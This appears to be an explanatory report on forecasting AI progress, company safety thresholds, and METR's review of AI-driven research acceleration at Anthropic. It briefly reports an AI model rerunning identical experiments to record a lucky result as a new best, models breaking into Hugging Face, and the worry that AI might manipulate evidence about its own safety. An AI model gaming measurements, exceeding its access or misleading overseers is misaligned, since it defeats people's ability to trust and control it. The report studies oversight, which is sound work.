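If the main mistake was doubting a faster trend, recognising such trends sooner would help. Epoch AI dates the 2024 speedup described earlier to April in its own index (90% faster) and to October in METR's time horizon (40% faster). It links both to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The dates are approximate. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the earliest reasoning models, came out in September 2024, five months after the supposed break in the index.

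An analyst can look for a break in a trend by checking whether two straight lines that meet at a possible break date fit the data much better than a single line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the method has to penalise the extra flexibility. A curve that fits past data well may still predict poorly, so Epoch AI fitted each candidate curve only to the scores of models released before a certain date, used it to predict the scores of later models, and recorded the errors. It then added the next model and repeated the process, comparing the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

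Progress clearly sped up on three of the four measures tested. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speedup. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

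A break in the trend becomes visible sooner when it is large and when scores vary little. Suppose an index has been rising by one point a month, and new models typically score within three points of the trend line. If progress speeds up by 90%, the gap between the new trend and the old one will grow by 0.9 points a month and take more than three months to exceed the usual scatter. If progress speeds up by 40%, it will take seven and a half months. One high score could also be luck, so an observer would want to see several.

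A change of pace can take longer to detect in practice than in simulations. Epoch AI's simulations, described earlier, detected a sudden doubling within two to three months, but Todd was still unsure about the 2024 break a year after it began.

Similarly, in spring 2026 Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether progress was speeding up again.

The main evidence for a new speedup was a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. It represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were luck, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run that the company couldn't keep repeating.

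One test Todd proposed was whether the model's 80% time horizon would reach about six hours. METR measured it at three hours and six minutes in May. By November, more than half a year after people began asking whether progress had sped up, they had a much better but still imprecise answer. METR's estimate for Anthropic that month, which covered unreleased models, pointed to a speedup, but its wide interval allowed for a fairly small one.

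### Current disagreement about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

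Panel members estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this happens by then, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

News reports can easily drop the condition, but it makes a difference. If there is a 20% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall median falls in the late 2050s. They also imply about a 20% chance by 2039. (These are rough figures, because they combine the medians of different answers.)

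Panellists in the same survey also forecast when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. If task length kept doubling every four to seven months, models would reach eight hours between early and autumn 2027. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Some caution about extending the trend is reasonable, but the experts' date implies that progress will slow considerably. If the panel is also too cautious about more distant milestones, its AGI dates may be too late.

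Others expect much faster progress. In spring 2026, Todd thought that existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could bring it in one or two. Sarma and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's January 2026 prediction that AI would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Kokotajlo, whose scenario of rapid progress is one of the best known, had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025.

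Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has long argued for later dates. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts show that someone with a fairly late median can still take an early arrival seriously, but the dates aren't directly comparable with LEAP's because the milestones differ.

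Much of the disagreement is about what the benchmarks mean. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still disagree by a decade about when AGI will arrive, if one thinks tidy tests leave out most of what makes real work difficult. More benchmark results won't settle this, so evidence about how well AI does messy work and how much it speeds up research would be more useful.

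### What can a decision-maker use?

Forecasts for the next six to 18 months are the most useful, if they start from recent data and give a range. For software time horizons, a sensible range would run from the slower long-term trend to the faster recent one, with some probability left for further acceleration or a plateau. Someone deciding when a safeguard must be ready should plan around the fast end of the range, because underestimating the pace would leave less time to prepare.

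Forecasters should probably give wider ranges than feel natural. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. Readers were overconfident on every question, whether they expected slow or fast progress.

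Forecasts also need frequent updating. A yearly review could miss a doubling in the pace of progress for most of a year, while a monthly one could pick up early signs and prompt a closer look. Writing down in advance which results would change the forecast, as Todd did for Mythos, makes it harder to explain away each surprising result as a fluke.

Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates for AGI as a weak signal, but consider the general movement towards earlier dates a strong one, since it appears in surveys, markets and models. They suggest using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for. For that, the chance of an early arrival is more useful than the median date. A government might do nothing about a milestone expected in the 2050s, but a one-in-five chance of reaching it by 2039 is high enough to justify some preparation now.

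Good short-range forecasts are also becoming easier to get. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. But policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how a licensing law would change the pace of AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

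## How do AI companies tie safety decisions to measured progress?

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, policies that commit them in advance to certain actions if their models reach certain abilities. In the usual "if-then" design, a company picks a capability threshold, decides how to test for it, and lists the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches it. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

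Tying safety decisions to measured progress suits people who disagree about forecasts. One manager may expect AI to be able to design weapons next year and another in ten years, but they can still agree on what the company should do if AI gains that ability.

The test has to give enough warning to get the safeguards ready. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer, so that a model would stay below a threshold even if its effective compute grew sixfold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that buffer lasts almost ten months. If progress is twice as fast, the buffer lasts about five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to predict how large it should be, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with an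 extra analysis within 30 days if it finds that an internal model poses certain risks to a significantly greater degree.

### A threshold that OpenAI reached

Under OpenAI's two-level framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

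On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the decision the next day and said the company was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

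Within days, the threshold led OpenAI to take the expensive step of slowing down. OpenAI also cited its models' break-in a few weeks earlier at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI also had to work out many of the safeguards in a hurry. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. That version committed OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified those responses. In August 2026, OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls.

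### Thresholds for automating AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research automation. Each company tracks what AI can do in place of researchers and how much faster AI progress has become.

| Framework | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Stronger security and monitoring, alignment testing and a published risk report; a delay only in certain competitive situations |
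| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Critical: AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | High: security controls. Critical: a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, or could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use |

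OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger speedup than Anthropic's threshold. If automation made AI progress three times as fast as in 2024, that speedup could meet Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's written policy calls for the stricter response. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but in August it announced plans to revise the framework.

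### When has progress doubled in speed?

In version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, "dramatic acceleration" means that automation has doubled the speed of progress. Anthropic would have to make two findings before declaring it.

The first requires AI capabilities overall to be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect. They must also be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period Anthropic has observed in which progress came without significant help from AI. A sustained period means at least three generations of models.

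For the second finding, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

Twice the speed means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally increases its training compute threefold each year, and its algorithms also become three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled in speed when effective compute grows 81-fold in one year. (Doubling the ninefold increase to 18-fold would be a much smaller change, equivalent to only about 1.3 years of normal progress.)

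The March 2025 version used larger numbers. In it, Anthropic estimated that growth in compute, better algorithms and improvements after pretraining together multiplied effective compute by about 35 each year from 2018 to 2024.

| | Normal growth per year | Growth at twice the speed | Doubling time, normal | Doubling time at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version | 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times | About 1,000 times, as Anthropic rounded it | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
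| July 2026 example | 3 × 3 = 9 times | 81 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |

Both versions set the threshold at two years of normal progress in one year, so the drop from 1,000 to 81 doesn't mean that the threshold became twelve times easier to reach. The older estimate included improvements after pretraining and assumed faster growth in compute, while the 9 is only an illustration.

A more important change is to the rate of progress that Anthropic counts as normal. Suppose a capability index rose by 8 points a year until 2024, and then by 15 because people invented a new training method. That is nearly double the 2018–2024 average, so it would almost meet the old threshold without any automation. The new definition also takes the fastest sustained period into account, so the index would have to rise by 30 points a year. This avoids a false alarm, but someone now has to decide when AI's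 help with research first became significant. If Anthropic chose too late a date, the baseline would include growth that AI had already sped up, and a real acceleration would look smaller.

Anthropic has revised the definition several times. The February 2026 version was unclear about whether it meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). The April version specified the rate of progress.

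The July version also dealt with the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 4, but AI tools kept it at 10. Progress would be two and a half times as fast as it would have been without AI, yet the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that the trend might well continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. That is reasonable as long as whatever is slowing progress persists. But if the cause were a temporary chip shortage, progress could speed up sharply when the shortage ended, and a threshold based on the overall rate would have given no warning.

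### What happens if the threshold is met?

Anthropic's policy lists responses for itself and, separately, for the whole industry. For itself, the company plans ambitious security research and complete logs of all critical AI development work. It would use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or AI systems. It also plans systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testers who are better than outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic would publish the results, subject to review by at least one independent expert. It started some of this work before the threshold was met, and had launched the security projects by April 2026.

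Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. At this stage AI might be producing much of the evidence about its own safety, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence.

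Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. The company promises to delay development or release in two situations, and both depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a model that meets the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
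| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor with weak protections has such a model, or soon will | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Applying these rules requires information about competitors' progress and safeguards, which is hard to get when the best models are unreleased. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. If so, the commitments will seldom require a delay, because each applies only when the evidence is clear or strong.

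### The end of the unilateral commitment to pause

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and can do less safety research. Anthropic also found its fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about safety. It wrote that no company had yet had to pause while careless rivals moved ahead, but that this looked likely enough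 to prepare for.

A pause by one company can delay the arrival of a dangerous ability by no more than that company's lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for six months. If its rivals keep going at the same speed, the closest one reaches the ability four months later than Anthropic would have, and Anthropic ends up two months behind. If Anthropic has no lead, the pause causes no delay. This supports Anthropic's decision to tie its main commitment to its lead.

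Critics objected that a commitment to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and that competition makes pausing hard. A company that drops the commitment because of competition is promising to pause only when pausing is easy. Since the 2025 changes, some had also worried that a company could gradually weaken its own rules. Defenders of the change could reply that the old commitment was never completely binding. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

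Much of the disagreement is about how rivals would respond to a pause. If they carried on, the pause would achieve little once they caught up. But a pause might also persuade other companies or governments to act, and a company that has promised to pause has a strong reason to finish its safeguards early. The critics seem to be right that the revision weakened this incentive, although Anthropic tries to replace it with public safety goals that it grades itself against.

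OpenAI made its safety rules depend on competitors before Anthropic did. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the April 2025 revision of those rules, OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

A company can also slow down without having promised to. Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks in 2026 and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Such a delay can help safety, but outsiders can't plan around it or tell when the company should have paused and didn't.

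### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first serious test of the acceleration threshold. Under version 3.1 of the policy, which applied at the time, the trigger was also a doubling in the speed of progress due to automation.

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automatically graded research tasks. If a model failed them, it lacked skills needed to speed up research, so Anthropic could rule out that it had reached the threshold. This stopped working as models improved. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an older threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

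Mythos Preview did even better, matching or exceeding what Anthropic counts as eight hours of expert work on every task with an open-ended score. In the model's system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic concluded that these tasks no longer provided evidence that a model was below the threshold.

The company then looked at its internal capability index, the AECI, which had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that earlier trend, which put it four to five months ahead.

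Anthropic measured how much progress had sped up by comparing the slope of the trend before and after a chosen break. Progress was 1.86 times as fast after the break if it was placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and about 4.3 times as fast if it was placed at Opus 4.6. The trigger is a twofold speedup, so whether the result reached it depended on where the break was placed.

The ratio varied so much because everything depended on one new model. If the extra 5.8 points had built up over five months, they would add 14 points a year to the old rate, nearly doubling it. If they had built up over two months, they would add 35 points a year and more than triple it. There were also few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its speed:

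1. Staff who had worked on the advances said that people had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time.
2. The index reflected help from earlier models during the development of Mythos Preview, while the threshold was about what Mythos Preview would do next.
3. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast.
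4. When Anthropic checked early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself, the contributions turned out to be smaller than people had thought, or to follow a method that a person had specified.

The first reason is the most direct, but outsiders can't verify it because Anthropic shared further details only with its external reviewers. The fourth is useful evidence about the model, though Anthropic notes that checking only the positive claims could have biased the result.

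Anthropic relied most on its everyday experience. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of applying the policy, judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. In one example, a user asked the model to make a program faster. After optimising it, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one such result as a new best. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months' work on the software around it.

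Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. The conclusion was probably right, but the framework had not worked as intended. Anthropic had set a measurable threshold, the results fell on both sides of it, and the company's own officer settled the matter largely by judgement.

### Redwood Research's criticism

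The fourfold productivity figure came from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. Anthropic reports that the median answer was about four times as much. It later described the poll as informal and voluntary.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that a fourfold productivity gain could mean very different things. Letting a programmer finish a certain task in a quarter of the time raises a company's productivity less than having everyone work, think and hold meetings four times as fast. If Anthropic had meant the stronger claim, the post's author would expect coding to be automated in about 1.3 years instead of four.

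The post also disputes Anthropic's estimate that productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold, to double the speed of progress. It uses a simple model in which researchers work *s* times as fast but have no more computing power for experiments:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × *s*^*a* + ⅓

The exponent *a* describes how much research depends on people's work as opposed to experiments. The fractions reflect an assumption that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. The post's best guess for *a* is 0.55, with 0.3 and 0.7 also somewhat plausible. The table shows the formula's result for each value.

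| Value of *a* | Speed of AI progress if researchers are 4 times as fast | Researcher speed needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | About 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

On this model, Anthropic's figure of about 40 would require *a* to be about 0.25, lower than any value the post considers. Anthropic may have a good argument for such a low value but has not published one. If research depends more on people than Anthropic believes, a true fourfold speedup would put the company close to or past the threshold.

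The author doubts that the true speedup is fourfold, and estimates that researchers were working as if they were about 1.55 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.55, this makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Redwood's criticism therefore shows only that Anthropic's published evidence was too vague to tell whether Mythos Preview crossed the threshold, even though the threshold depends on this kind of estimate.

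The post also makes a good objection to Anthropic's second reason. If earlier, weaker models had caused a large acceleration, we should expect a more capable model to cause an even larger one. Evidence of that acceleration may be out of date, but it would still make a crossing more likely.

Other evidence about productivity is also hard to interpret. In a July 2026 analysis of how much code Anthropic was producing, METR (2026) estimated that, under one set of assumptions, AI made researchers 2.33 to 2.66 times as productive. It warned that the estimate could be too high if AI writes longer code than people do for the same purpose, or writes a lot of code that is barely useful.

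### METR's review of an earlier risk report

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from a staff survey, which METR thought provided little information about the overall risk. The survey had few participants, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

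METR also criticised the argument itself, saying that Anthropic had paid too little attention to the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. A company that watches only for a model that can replace its whole research staff could miss a dangerous acceleration that begins while people still do part of the work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's own tests and the model's public record since release supported that conclusion, but METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither the risk report nor the review applies to Mythos Preview.

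METR recommended running larger surveys with more detailed answer options and collecting other evidence that could give earlier warning of AI progress. Such evidence had become more important by August 2026, when Anthropic judged that the acceleration threshold had still not been met but, as SiliconANGLE reported, was less confident than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also had a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release, though it was not slowing development more broadly.

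## How can outsiders tell whether AI is speeding up its own development?

Anthropic judged in August 2026 that it had not met its acceleration threshold, based on records that hardly anyone outside the company had seen. To check such a judgement, an outsider has to find out whether the company's progress has sped up and, if so, whether AI is the reason. Public data is more useful for the first question than for the second. In its April analysis of public scores, Epoch AI showed that progress had sped up, but it linked the change to reasoning models, which people could have developed without much help from AI.

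METR has looked for more direct signs in public records. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked whether language models had increased the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. In another note, METR separated the contributions of humans from those of AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. Anyone can see who contributed what in such a contest, but a trick that helps a small model may not help a frontier model, and companies have little reason to reveal their best methods there.

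METR also studied 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code, a programming agent, to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. But its staff mostly evaluate models and don't train frontier ones. Someone has to look inside a company that develops frontier models to learn how much AI speeds up that work.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to investigate this question, and a small team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Reporters Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR mainly examined whether the growth of Anthropic's internal capabilities had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. They add that METR is funded by donations and takes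 no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of what it could see. For the first question, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. For the second, it had figures on training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, as well as internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met the team often. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of pre-agreed topics, excluding the most sensitive.

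Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore mostly analysed data that Anthropic had collected, and an evaluator in that position can miss records it doesn't know to ask for. Even so, no outside group had published anything based on comparable access to a frontier company's research.

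### Has Anthropic's progress sped up?

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this against everything else the team had seen, most of its members concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

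| METR's estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Lorica reports the lowest figure in the second row, which is well outside the confidence interval in the first. The choice of method therefore adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. If the true figure were 1.1 times, there would be almost no speedup to explain.

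The third row may point to a problem with the baseline. A ratio can be high because recent progress is fast or because earlier progress was slow, and METR acknowledges that it might have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. For example, a company that used to gain 10 points a year while its competitors gained 14, and that now gains 20, has doubled its own speed but is only about 1.4 times as fast as its competitors used to be. Some of its acceleration could come from catching up, which is easier than inventing everything first.

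METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a language model can grade. AI has improved fastest on these tasks, which are also the easiest to train on. Anthropic's models could be getting better at them twice as fast as before while still improving at the old rate in choosing research directions. METR was more uncertain about how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

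Other considerations point the opposite way. METR notes that some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, which an average over the year would partly hide. It also found signs that the AECI had at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected to find much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This is some reassurance that METR didn't just find what it expected. Based on the published evidence, Anthropic's progress on gradable tasks has very likely sped up, but the factor could easily be 1.5 instead of 2.

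### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR had good reason to be surprised. Companies have kept progressing mostly by using more and more compute, and each improvement in training methods tends to be harder to find than the last. For progress to speed up, some input to research has to grow faster than before.

METR is confident that training compute, an obvious candidate, was not the cause, because Anthropic's training compute had not been growing faster than before. METR then had to choose among the remaining explanations. Anthropic might have hired more or better researchers, given them more chips for experiments, or found an unusually productive idea, or AI might have been helping its researchers get more done.

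METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration as of October 2026. Lorica reports that METR's tentative estimate was about 80%, and adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people do research and rarely contributed fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

The 80% is safest to read as "most of it", because there is more than one valid way to calculate one cause's share of an acceleration. Suppose that AI alone would make research 1.5 times as fast, that a new source of training data alone would do the same, and that together they make it 2.25 times as fast. An analyst who counts AI first would credit it with 0.5 of the 1.25 gained, or 40%. An analyst who measures how much speed the company would lose without AI would credit it with 0.75 of the 1.25, or 60%.

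The best way to measure AI's contribution would be to have some randomly chosen teams at Anthropic work without AI for a few months. A company in a race would hardly agree to that, so METR had to infer the cause of the speedup from the timing of changes, the growth of other inputs and what staff said. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. The public can therefore check the claimed speedup to some extent, but has to take METR's conclusion about its cause largely on trust.

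METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration, and found no evidence that a shortage of data, new algorithms, or compute for training or experiments would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Even so, people planning safeguards should probably allow for further acceleration, since METR's evidence gives little reason to expect a slowdown.

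### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic left the main conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

This weakens the report considerably. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have estimated 1.4 instead of 2 from the same evidence. Since nobody else can see that evidence, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

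Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine.

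Investors accept something similar from financial auditors, who read a company's private accounts and publish an opinion on them. But auditors follow detailed common standards, and investors can sue them for carelessness. No agreed method exists yet for auditing the speed of AI research. A second team with the same access as METR, working separately, would be a useful check even if Anthropic redacted that team's report just as heavily.

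Under this arrangement, METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which let outsiders learn how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

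Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but suggested a comfortable margin when there was hardly any. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Are Anthropic's staff 12 times as productive?

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to the Indian Express's account of a METR report. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from informal Slack polls and interviews.

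Such answers may be unreliable. People who like a tool are more likely to answer a poll about it. Few of Anthropic's researchers are likely to have worked without AI recently, so they have to imagine what they would have produced without it. They may also count work they would never have bothered to do by hand, such as a tenth version of a chart.

METR also has experimental evidence that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them about 20% longer with AI.

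The developers therefore overestimated their own speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting Anthropic's figure by the same factor would reduce it from 12 times to eight, but there is no reason to expect that factor to apply to other people using much better AI. The trial does show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool is helping them.

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In its update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

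METR considers these results unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others left out the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. For example, if AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% of the time overall. But if the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial will show a saving of only 17%. METR also paid less than in the first trial, which changed who took part, and had trouble timing people who used several AI agents at once.

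So trials now tend to underestimate the benefit of AI, while self-reports probably overestimate it, and the gap between them is wide. Part of the gap depends on what people are asked. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how AI had changed the speed of their work and its value. The median estimate was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, because finishing more tasks adds less value if the extra ones matter less. METR's own staff gave comparatively low estimates, which METR sees as a reason to be sceptical of the rest.

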